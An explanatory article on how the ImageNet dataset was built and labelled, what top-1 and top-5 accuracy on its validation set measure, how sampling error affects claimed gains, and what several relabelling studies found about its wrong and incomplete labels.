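# Dataset bias in ImageNet and what its benchmark accuracy measures

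## What is ImageNet, and what does an accuracy score on it report?

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories by what they show. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building it in 2007 and took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. When researchers say "accuracy on ImageNet", they nearly always mean accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a subset with 1,000 categories that has been the standard test of image recognition since 2012.

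The task is image classification. A program (a "model") takes in a photograph and picks, from a fixed list of categories ("classes"), the one that names what the photograph shows. The ImageNet-1k list includes red fox, stingray, water bottle, velvet, restaurant and 120 breeds of dog. No class contains another, so the list has miniature schnauzer but no general "dog" class. Every photograph has exactly one label, called its original label, which comes from the web search that found the picture and the paid online workers who checked it.

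*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes three sets of photographs: 1,281,167 for training (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 for validation (50 per class) and 100,000 for testing (100 per class). Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its guesses fit the training labels. A model with that many adjustable numbers can memorise the training photographs, so a high score on them is poor evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. People use the validation set to make choices such as how large to build the network or when to stop training. Those choices favour whatever suits those particular 50,000 photographs, so a fair final evaluation needs a third set that played no part in them. The ImageNet-1k organisers kept the test labels private and scored the guesses that teams submitted. The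 validation labels are public, and papers today report accuracy on the validation set, using it as a test set.

### Top-1, top-5 and the yearly challenge

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the model's first guess matches the original label. Top-5 accuracy is the share on which any of its first five guesses matches. Russakovsky and colleagues allow five guesses because each image has only one label but may show several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the model can't know which fruit was labelled. They also tried a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. The competing teams ranked in the same order on all three measures, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

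Top-5 accuracy checks only whether the correct label is among a model's five guesses, which can give odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, imagine a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. The guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would count as correct, while two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as wrong, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

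ImageNet accuracy became the field's standard measure through a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017. The winning top-5 error (the share of images on which all five guesses miss) was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners relied on image features designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the training photographs by sliding small filters across them. Its error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version trained on extra data.) The next year most entrants used convolutional networks, and the best error fell to 11.7%. It was 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and about 2.3% in 2017, when the organisers ended the contest because they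 no longer considered the problem a challenge. By then researchers routinely used ImageNet to show that a new method worked, and they continued to do so afterwards.

Reported scores have since moved from top-5 to top-1 accuracy, which makes old and new figures easy to confuse. AlexNet's 16.4% error is a top-5 accuracy of 83.6%, which looks close to the top-1 scores of 2026. Its top-1 accuracy is far lower. *MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracies on the validation set of 56.52% for the copy of AlexNet in TorchVision (a widely used software library), 76.13% for ResNet-50 (a standard network from 2015), and 84.06% for the newer ConvNeXt-Base.

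### The best scores in 2026

The top reported accuracy on ImageNet has hardly changed in four years. In January 2026, the best entry on OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, was still CoCa, a model from May 2022, at 91.0%. The next two had 90.98% and 90.94%. *OmniVec2* (2025) reports 93.6% in one passage and 89.3% in another. The higher figure is probably a mistake, since it is also the model's score on a video dataset, and the leaderboard lists 89.3%.

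In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested ten models. The highest accuracy against the original labels was 91.33%, from EVA-02, a supervised model, meaning one trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k's own labels. This figure is not quite comparable with the leaderboard's because they left out 1,886 validation images in which their annotators found nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. SigLIP2-g reached 86.74%. It is a zero-shot model, meaning one that classifies the images from the class names without training on ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4, a multimodal large language model that accepts images and answers in text, reached 72.54%.

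Volkov and colleagues call top-1 accuracy on the validation set the most universally reported metric in visual recognition, and the papers of 2026 support this. Most people who report it design vision networks, and they obtain it in different ways. *ViT-5* (2026) presents a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) does the same for very small networks modelled on the fruit fly's visual system, and reports 66.53% for one with 3.7 million parameters. Others use linear probing, which freezes a network trained on other data and fits only a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet-1k's training labels. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) applies this method to the internals of a multimodal model. Training from scratch and linear probing measure different things, even when papers report both under the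 heading "ImageNet-1K".

### How much of a score is luck

A model with 90% accuracy classified 45,000 of the 50,000 photographs in the validation set correctly. The score matters mainly as an estimate of how often the model would be right on new photographs from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this estimate to be sound: the model must be independent of the evaluation images, the images must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

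The third condition needs only elementary statistics. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n images, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the score and p due to random sampling of the test images) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 50,000, that is √(0.09/50,000), or about 0.13 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is 90% plus or minus 0.26 points, or about 130 images.

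Russakovsky and colleagues found the same thing by resampling. They drew test images at random, with replacement, until they had a new set as large as the original, scored each team on it, and repeated this at least 20,000 times to measure how much the scores varied. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.66%, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 6.40% to 6.92%. The runner-up's interval began at 7.05%. In 2012 the gap between first and second was almost ten points, so large that sampling error hardly mattered.

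Some recent papers claim improvements based on small differences in accuracy. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports a linear-probe score of 88.85%, against 88.80% for the best competitor, a lead of about 25 photographs, and describes its model as outperforming every encoder tested. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a new state of the art for linear probing at 89.3%, while the same team's model without outside data scores 89.1%. Other gains are bigger. ViT-5 scores 86.0%, against 85.4% for the previous best network of its type, and *CoCAViT* (2025) reports 83.6%, against 83.1% for a rival of similar size.

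The interval of 0.26 points applies to a single score, however, so it is not quite right for judging these gaps. Two models tested on the same photographs tend to fail on many of the same ones, and a set that is a little too easy or too hard raises or lowers both scores. The gap between them depends on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are m of those, the standard error of the lead is roughly √m images. If MoE-ViE and its competitor differ in this way on 5% of the validation set, or 2,500 images, the standard error is 50 images, and two equally good models could easily produce a lead of 25 by chance. For 25 images to pass the usual 95% threshold, the two would have to differ on fewer than about 160 of the 50,000 images, which is implausible for networks built by separate teams. ViT-5's lead of about 300 images passes however much the two models' errors overlap,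 and CoCAViT's lead of 250 passes in any realistic case.

A lead that passes this test could still have causes other than a better design. The formula accounts only for chance in which photographs ended up in the set. Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes its score, as does changing the image size or training recipe.

Average accuracy over 1,000 classes can also hide large differences between them. Russakovsky and colleagues recorded the best top-5 accuracy that any team achieved on each class between 2012 and 2014. It was 100% on 121 classes but 59.0% on the hardest. Hook, water bottle, velvet and restaurant were among the difficult classes. Accuracy on a single class is much less certain than overall accuracy. With 50 validation images in a class, the confidence interval around 90% is more than eight percentage points each way.

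### What the score is evidence for

Using four times as many photographs would halve the sampling error, but it would not reduce dataset bias, the systematic ways in which a dataset's images or labels differ from the part of the world they represent. Dog breeds make up 12% of the classes in ImageNet-1k and therefore 12% of the score, whether there are 50,000 validation images or ten million. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average ImageNet-1k class, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark. A narrow interval around 90% means that the estimate is precise for photographs of this kind, but accuracy may differ on other kinds.

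Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a rule from psychological testing that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that stronger conclusions need more of them. People draw at least four conclusions from an ImageNet score.

The most modest claim is that the model will do about as well on new images gathered and labeled in the same way. This requires only the three statistical conditions. Independence is the doubtful one, because researchers have been adjusting models based on their scores on the same public images for over a decade. The claim can be tested directly by repeating the collection process and scoring the old models on the new images. Researchers who did this found lower scores, and the debate since has been about why.

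It is harder to infer a model's accuracy on other photographs, such as a hospital's or a shopper's, which are taken for other purposes and have other things in the frame. No formula helps, because the 50,000 images are not a sample of those photographs. The only evidence is results on other collections, and Freiesleben and Zezulka judge from those results that absolute scores fall sharply even after small changes in the data.

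Judging which of two models is better requires less of the test in one respect. A test that is too easy or has some wrong labels may affect both models about equally and leave their order unchanged. Freiesleben and Zezulka find much stronger evidence for rankings, which mostly carry over to other datasets, and they would limit the use of ImageNet scores to rankings. However, that evidence comes from comparing models whose scores are some way apart, so it doesn't support ranking one model above another on a lead of 25 photographs.

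ViT-5 argues that its steady gains on ImageNet-1k are strong evidence of better visual learning and of a network fit to replace existing ones for general use, because ImageNet-1k is the most widely used benchmark for such networks. Wide use makes scores easy to compare, but it is not evidence that picking one label out of 1,000 is a good stand-in for recognising things in general. Part of the difficulty is that "image classification" has no agreed boundary beyond the list of tests people have built for it, so there is no population of all recognition tasks from which ImageNet could be a sample.

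## How were the images chosen and labelled?

Each ImageNet photograph was originally labelled with the search term that the dataset's builders used to find it. Paid workers then accepted or rejected the match, but they did not choose the label from a list and were not asked what else was in the picture. Many of the dataset's peculiarities arise because the label was chosen before anyone had looked at the photograph.

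### A dictionary with pictures

In the mid-2000s most researchers in object recognition worked on better algorithms and tested them on small collections, such as the popular Caltech101, which had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Fei-Fei Li thought the shortage of data mattered more. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk on ImageNet's history, she and Jia Deng described the problem as overfitting, the memorising of training examples, which is more likely when there are few of them. Deng, the project's first doctoral student, explained in his thesis, *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (2012), why ImageNet should have so many categories. He cited psychologists' estimate that there are around 30,000 visual categories, while earlier vision research had dealt with a couple of hundred at most.

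The list of categories came from WordNet. Each of its groups of synonyms (a "synset") has a short definition and links to broader and narrower ones, so that German shepherd sits under dog and dog under mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the collection, planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, some 50 million in all. The project stopped at under a third of that number. (*Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives about 32,000 categories for the 2011 release, but Deng's thesis has 22,000.)

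ImageNet started from a dictionary instead of asking people what they saw in pictures. An online game called ESP had collected labels the second way, by having two players type words for the same image and try to match each other. Deng and colleagues objected that players tend to type "bird" where "sparrow" would be more precise, and that a word like "bank" may mean a riverside or a financial institution. A fixed list of meanings avoids both problems and makes very narrow categories possible. It also limits the collection to things that have an English noun, and some nouns are hard to illustrate. About a fifth of the synsets in the 2009 version had very few images, either because the web had few (vespertilian bat) or because no photograph can really show the idea (two-year-old horse).

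### From a noun to a pile of candidates

For each synset, the team sent every synonym to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so they added queries that combined the synonym with a word from the broader category if that word also appeared in the synset's definition. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per synset.

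A photograph of a whippet asleep on a couch, with a tennis ball by its nose, might be uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr with the caption "our whippet". A search for "whippet" would find it, and it would become a candidate image for the whippet synset. With the caption "Sunday afternoon", the search would probably miss it, however clearly it showed the dog. If the caption mentioned only the ball, the photograph could be collected for the tennis ball synset instead. A caption that mentioned both might put it in both synsets, since the duplicate check that Deng and colleagues describe works within a single synset.

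The search favours photographs that somebody has described with the name of the object in them. People are more likely to write "whippet" when the dog is the main subject than when it is in the background, which may be part of the reason that objects in ImageNet-1k fill so much of the frame. The search also loses some of the distinctions WordNet makes between senses of a word, because the search engine receives the word without its definition. A query for "nail" can return fingernails as easily as metal nails.

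Image search results in those years were also mostly wrong. Deng and colleagues estimated that around 10% were correct, so they collected 10,000 candidates to get at most 1,000 usable photographs, and people had to remove the rest.

### Why the workers answered yes or no

Li first planned to hire students. The 2017 talk assumes 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each, three people checking every candidate, and a top speed of two images per second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working nonstop (about 80 years of ordinary working weeks). She then planned to let an algorithm do part of the sorting, but the team dropped the idea, reasoning that a dataset made by machine can only match the best algorithms of its time. The objection is stronger for a test set, because an algorithm that throws out whatever it can't recognise leaves a test on which similar algorithms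 do well.

The third plan for labelling the images used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Each saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one synset and a link to its Wikipedia page, and marked the images that contained the object described. The instructions told them to accept an image even if it was cluttered, contained other objects or showed the object partly hidden. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, who later rebuilt the procedure, report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that workers originally saw grids of 48 images and were told to avoid drawings and paintings. A few still got through. Russakovsky and colleagues examined GoogLeNet's mistakes on 1,500 test images and found paintings, sketches and plush toys among the misclassified images.

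The whippet photograph now appears in a grid of 48 images under the heading "whippet". A worker looks for a slender dog, finds one, and clicks. Nobody asks the worker about the couch or the ball, although "studio couch" and "tennis ball" are also ImageNet-1k classes. The worker also doesn't have to consider whether the dog is an Italian greyhound, a smaller breed with a similar shape that has its own class. If the owner had mistaken an Italian greyhound for a whippet, many workers would still click on the photograph.

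Asking workers to choose from all 1,000 classes would have caught more of these cases, but it would have been much slower. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test images this way, at about one image per minute, compared with two per second for yes-or-no questions. At that speed, one person would need more than ten working years to label the 1.28 million training images once. The labels would also have been unreliable, because untrained people's most common mistake was overlooking a class they did not know was on the list. The yes-or-no question prevents that mistake by showing workers the class, but they then judge each photograph against only that class.

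### How many votes an image needed

Workers click carelessly, and they disagree, especially on narrow categories. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether each of three photographs showed a Burmese cat. All six accepted one photograph, four accepted another and three accepted the last. The team therefore had several workers judge each image and kept only images that received a "convincing majority" of yes votes.

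How large a majority was convincing depended on the category. For each synset the team drew a random sample of candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each. From those votes they built a table of the probability that an image was good, given the yes and no votes it had so far. For every remaining candidate they collected votes until the probability passed a threshold set in advance. Here is part of the table for two synsets:

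| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |

If the threshold were 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat". For "cat", the odds are about 6 to 1 after one yes vote and about 32 to 1 after two. For "Burmese cat", they are 2.2 to 1 after one, 4.9 to 1 after two and 9 to 1 after three.

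For "Burmese cat", the second yes multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and the third by about 1.8. If workers made their mistakes independently, each further yes should multiply the odds by the same factor. The decline is small and comes from a sample, but it is what shared mistakes would produce. More votes protect well against careless clicks but much less against a confusion common to most people, such as taking another brown cat for a Burmese. Deng and colleagues describe no expert answer key for this step, so an image was "good" if enough ordinary people agreed that it was.

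Secondary accounts tend to replace this rule with a fixed number of workers per image. One popular version has three workers labelling every image, which matches the figure in the early cost estimate but not the procedure in the papers. Recht and colleagues recruited at least ten workers for every image and call this similar to ImageNet, but in the 2009 paper the minimum of ten applies only to the initial sample. Nobody can reconstruct the counts from the publications. As Recht and colleagues point out, the publications do not give the thresholds for each class, and the fullest description of the algorithm, in Deng's thesis, omits details needed to run it again.

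The labelling rule drops photographs whose labels are wrong and those whose labels are right but hard to confirm, such as a whippet seen from behind at dusk, without distinguishing between the two. The 2009 version kept a little over 600 images per synset out of more than 10,000 candidates, so it dropped over nine in ten. Most of those were surely bad search results. But the remaining photographs are ones that ordinary people could quickly match to a name, so ImageNet accuracy measures how well a model classifies photographs of that kind.

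### Selection frequency

Recht and colleagues define an image's selection frequency as the fraction of annotators who, shown the image and a class, say that the image contains that class. The three Burmese cat photographs above have selection frequencies of 50%, 67% and 100%. If 40 people judge the sleeping whippet and 34 click on it, its selection frequency is 85%.

Selection frequency is the share of workers who judged that an image matched its label. A high value usually means that the object is easy to recognise, and a low one that the picture is confusing or the label wrong. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows that validation images labelled "throne" become easier to identify as thrones as selection frequency rises. Selection frequency also varies by class. Recht and colleagues found that most African elephant images scored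 between 80% and 100%, while photographs of nails scored much lower because workers confused the fastener with fingernails, even though they were shown the definition.

An image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept it as an example of its class, depends on the annotators as well as the image. Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into their own Mechanical Turk tasks and measured an average selection frequency of 71%. Engstrom and colleagues later got 85.2% on validation images with the same task, after screening workers and changing the mix of images in each grid. The measurement is also noisy for any single image. If 80% of all possible annotators would accept an image, the standard error of its measured frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 13 percentage points, with ten annotators, and about 6 points with 40.

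### How the organisers picked the 1,000 classes

The yearly challenge needed a fixed list of classes, much shorter than ImageNet's. Russakovsky and colleagues report that for 2010 the organisers drew synsets at random from those available, then removed by hand the ones they thought too obscure. In 2011 they added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object, and 321 classes changed. For example, they removed "New Zealand beach" because a beach has no clear edges to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 more classes with breeds of dog, and the list has stayed the same since. Of the 1,000 classes from 2010, 639 were still in use in 2014.

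The organisers included many dog breeds to test fine-grained classification, which means separating categories that look very much alike. ImageNet had plenty of dogs, with 147 categories in 2009. The announcement for the 2012 contest (ImageNet, 2012) includes a separate new task on dog breeds alone. The 90 added breeds brought the total to 120, so about 30 must have been on the list already. Some accounts misread this as "90 of the 120 breeds". *Datasets* counts 118 and leaves out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The difference of two probably depends on which wild dogs one counts as breeds.

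The same chapter calls the motive for the exact choice of classes "not entirely clear". The organisers did give reasons for the dogs and the boxes, but the description is fair for the rest, since "not too obscure" is a judgement and the paper gives no criterion for it. The resulting selection is lopsided. By the chapter's count, only three of the 1,000 classes (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) are kinds of people.

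Some of the classes have narrower synsets beneath them in ImageNet, which the organisers ignored for the challenge, although people often describe the classes as the bottom level of the WordNet tree.

The 1,000 classes are not a sample of the things people see or need to recognise. Even the random draw in 2010 included only synsets the team had finished by then.

### Two collections, one for training and one for testing

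The training photographs came from ImageNet. For validation and testing, the organisers collected 150,000 new ones, using the same kind of queries and the same voting, and removed any that also appeared in the training data. They then randomly assigned a third of these to the validation set and the rest to the test set. If our whippet ended up in the validation set, a first guess of "tennis ball" would count as wrong, as with the strawberry and the apple.

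The organisers split the new photographs at random between the validation and test sets, so the two sets should be equally hard, apart from sampling error. This supports using one in place of the other, at least for a model that nobody has tuned on the validation images. According to Recht and colleagues, the training images came from several engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. The organisers' page mentions "flickr and other search engines" for the new images, which is consistent with this but gives no proportions. So even the standard score involves a small distribution shift, from a mixed set of web images to images almost all from Flickr.

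### The designers' own checks

Deng and colleagues tested their labels by drawing 80 synsets at random from various depths of the mammal and vehicle branches and asking a separate group of people to verify each image. On average, 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues expected the same accuracy for the challenge because the procedure had not changed. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, again an accuracy of 99.7%. With so few errors, the true error rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.8%.

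ImageNet's creators measured variety by averaging all the images of a synset and saving the result as a losslessly compressed file. If every elephant stands in the middle facing left, the average still looks like an elephant, but if the elephants vary in position and pose, it is a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file. On four animals (elephant, okapi, panda and platypus), ImageNet's averages made smaller files than those of Caltech101. The test reflects variety in position, pose and background, but it would not detect a lack of variety in, say, the countries where people took the photographs.

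Russakovsky and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were weakest on fine distinctions, such as species of birds, and described this as a trade-off for labelling so many images on a reasonable budget with non-experts. Their 99.7% figure measures precision, the share of images in a class that belong there, as judged by someone who can already see the proposed label. The sleeping whippet counts as correct on that measure, and so does a bird labelled as the wrong species if the checker can't tell the two species apart. Researchers who later compared the labels with the alternatives found error rates many times higher.

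## How many of the labels are wrong, and why?

The most thorough re-examination of the validation set, published by Volkov and colleagues in August 2026, found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, some forty times the 0.3% that the organisers found when they checked their own work. A third of the photographs show things from several ImageNet-1k classes, so a single label is incomplete. Other counts of wrong labels range from about 6% to 16%, partly because some researchers checked more thoroughly than others, but mostly because they used different rules for when a label counts as wrong.

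### Letting people choose

The original workers saw one proposed label and answered yes or no. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested how readily workers accept other labels when asked this way. They took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and gathered about 14 possible labels for each, combining the original label with guesses from ten models. Nine Mechanical Turk workers then judged each label separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other label at least as often as the original one. Sometimes both labels were right because the picture showed two things, but workers also accepted up to ten labels for pictures in which people saw only one object.

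Next, the team showed workers the most plausible labels side by side and asked them to pick one for each separate object and to say which object was the main one. Workers now accepted far fewer labels. They found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the original label. In photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet), for example, they tended to choose "military uniform".

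Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to choose which images to check. It estimates from a model's predicted probabilities how many labels are wrong, then flags that many images, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeds that of the label. Five workers looked at each of the 5,440 validation images it flagged and said whether the image showed the original label's class, the model's alternative, both or neither. They confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. This is a lower bound, since the workers didn't check the other 44,560 images.

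In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabeled the whole validation set and called the new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Six models together proposed about seven labels per image. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters judged each of these, seeing up to eight proposed labels at once, and answered yes to a label only if they were 95% sure that the object was there. A statistical method then combined their answers, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 with none.

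### Starting again with trained annotators

These three studies kept ImageNet's class definitions and had crowd workers choose among labels that models had suggested. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and had them label all 50,000 images from scratch to create ReImageNet.

The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator could learn the differences within a group instead of keeping the whole list in mind. Before labelling, the annotator looked through the photographs of each class and wrote down what they showed, changing the class name if necessary. The WordNet definition of "ear", for example, means a spike of grain, but most of the pictures show corn. The original procedure had started with the definition and then matched pictures to it. Annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it, with suggestions from two models.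 The team occasionally gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to compare their work.

The team had expected to write the rules once, but kept changing them as annotators ran into cases that nobody had foreseen. At first, annotators had to label every visible object, so in one photograph of a balloon they labelled a minivan and its wheels, which they could make out only by zooming in. The labels came to depend on how hard each person had looked, so the team limited them to objects that a person notices within about five seconds of first seeing the picture. Annotators also asked whether a toy gun is a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team decided to label such objects but tag them as renditions or reflections.

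Each change left some images labelled under old rules, so the annotators are now going over the whole set again. This time they see suggestions from multimodal models. The team had earlier looked at difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with its annotators, and in about half of those cases the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. In the other half they were right and the model was wrong. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes from the second pass. Their published counts are:

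| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| The original label and others | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One label, not the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, none the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows total 6,036 images, which is the 12%. Most of the other labels are correct, either as the only label the image needs or as one of several. The usual scoring method assumes that every image has exactly one correct label, but only 57% do.

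### Where the errors come from

Some labels are plainly wrong. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labelled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and a cliff. Beyer and colleagues give the examples of a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". The yes-or-no question makes both mistakes easy to make. Tsipras and colleagues found that no worker saw the labelled class in 150 (1.5%) of the images they studied.

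Much more often, the picture shows several objects and the label names only one. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, give the extreme case of a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a printer and an iPod. Some combinations are nearly unavoidable, since "sports car" and "car wheel" are both classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a perfect model picking one of the correct labels at random for each image in the "desktop computer" class would match the original label only 30% of the time. The training images have the same problem. An automatic relabelling described in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* found two or more labels for 20.5% of them.

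A photograph of several things can also turn up in several searches, and ImageNet contains many such duplicates. Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with an exact copy in the training set, always under a different label. Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues had reported the same number in 2022. The organisers apparently checked for duplicates only within each class. The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical images with different labels, and a model that gives both copies the same answer can match only one of the labels.

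Copies of test images in the training data usually inflate a model's score, because it can memorise the answers, but ImageNet's exact duplicates lower the score because their training and validation labels differ. When Kisel and colleagues removed these duplicates, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, rose from 85.56% to 86.57%. They found another 269 validation images that closely resemble training images, such as a different crop or a second photo of the same dam. Removing those made almost no difference, because most of them have the same label as the training image they resemble.

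Some classes mean the same thing or overlap. No ImageNet-1k class contains another in WordNet's tree, but in ordinary use a bathtub is a tub, and an elephant with tusks is a tusker. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", so nobody could reliably sort photographs into those two classes. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes that overlap with others, are parts of others or usually appear together with them.

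Look-alike species are a harder problem, because an ordinary annotator doesn't notice the mistake. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel the validation images of four animals from the weasel family. The original label was right for 68% of the images in "mink", 44% in "weasel", 32% in "polecat" and 2% (one of 50) in "black-footed ferret". Of the images labeled "black-footed ferret", 80% show domestic ferrets, which have no class in ImageNet-1k. This is probably because WordNet lists "ferret" as a synonym for the wild species, and a search for "ferret" mostly finds pets.

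As with the Burmese cats, more votes would not have fixed this, and Kisel and colleagues conclude that one expert is better than any number of crowd workers on such classes. Even the expert could not identify the animal for certain in 30% of the "mink" images. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) reviewed all 269 wild-animal classes, more than a quarter of ImageNet-1k, with ecologists and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

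In other classes the name does not fit the pictures. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the photographs show sunglasses, which also have their own class. "Tiger cat" is meant to be a striped domestic cat, but the term is also used for several small wild cats of Central and South America, and the class contains those as well as many tigers. OpenCLIP, a zero-shot model, classified 24% of the class's training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues take as an estimate of the true share.

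Finally, the validation images of a class sometimes differ from its training images. The organisers collected the validation images up to three years later, mostly from Flickr. The "canoe" class contains mainly canoes in the training set and only kayaks in the validation set, so a model that learned to label only canoes as "canoe" would get all 50 validation images wrong. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. Those labels are correct, but the images are not independent samples, and a model's accuracy on the class depends largely on whether it recognises that building.

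### Why the counts disagree

Kisel and colleagues compared the relabellings available in 2024. More than one study had examined 57.2% of the validation images, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation set. So they disagreed on about two in five of the images they had in common. Where they agreed, they kept the original label nearly 94% of the time.

Their estimates of how many images need several labels differ by a factor of three. Volkov and colleagues list these figures, including one from a 2020 study by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues:

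| Study | Images with several labels | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 597 | 5,440 | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 7,443 | 50,000 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 3,657 | 20,000 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 2,156 | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 16,666 | 50,000 | 33.3% |

The lowest figure, 11.0%, is the share among only the images that Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged as possible errors. As a share of all 50,000 validation images, it would be 1.2%. ReaL's 14.9% is too low because half of the images kept their single original label when six models agreed on it. A photograph can have an obvious main object that every model names and still show other things. Among the images that people checked, Beyer and colleagues put the share with several labels at about 29%.

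Tsipras and colleagues told workers to choose one label per object, so a computer could not be labelled both "laptop" and "notebook". ReImageNet allows several labels for one object. A woollen cardigan is labelled "cardigan" and "wool", and an agaric automatically also gets the label "mushroom". This difference explains only a small part of the gap, since just 912 of the 16,666 images appear to have all their labels on one object. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate mainly to their early rule of labelling everything visible. They have since narrowed that rule, so the rate may fall somewhat as the second pass continues.

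The share of wrong labels also depends on what counts as wrong. In the images that Tsipras and colleagues studied, it is 1.5% if a label is wrong only when none of the nine workers saw the object, and about 20% if it is wrong whenever people choose a different main object. Some of those disagreements are the workers' own mistakes, for example over dog breeds. Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors 597 images in which most workers saw both the original label and the alternative. Under ReImageNet's rules, those labels would be correct but incomplete. Without them, the error rate falls from 5.83% to 4.6%.

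Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied the same rule to ReImageNet and ReaL, counting an original label as wrong if neither its class nor an equivalent one was among the new labels, or if the image had no new label. This makes 11.1% of the original labels wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. The first figure is below 12% mainly because Guo set aside the 2% of images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as unsure. The two relabellings give the same verdict on the original label for 86% of the images, but in most of these cases the label is right under both. 3,008 labels are wrong under both, 2,402 under ReImageNet alone and 4,448 under ReaL alone, so less than a third of the labels that are wrong under at least one are wrong under both.

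Guo attributes ReaL's higher figure mainly to the images for which its raters accepted no label, and the published numbers support this. The original label is among the ReaL labels for 90% of the images that have any, which leaves about 4,700 wrong ones. Adding the 3,163 images without a ReaL label brings the total to about 7,800, or 15.7% of the validation set. So about two-fifths of the labels counted as wrong belong to images for which the raters were not sure enough of any label to accept it.

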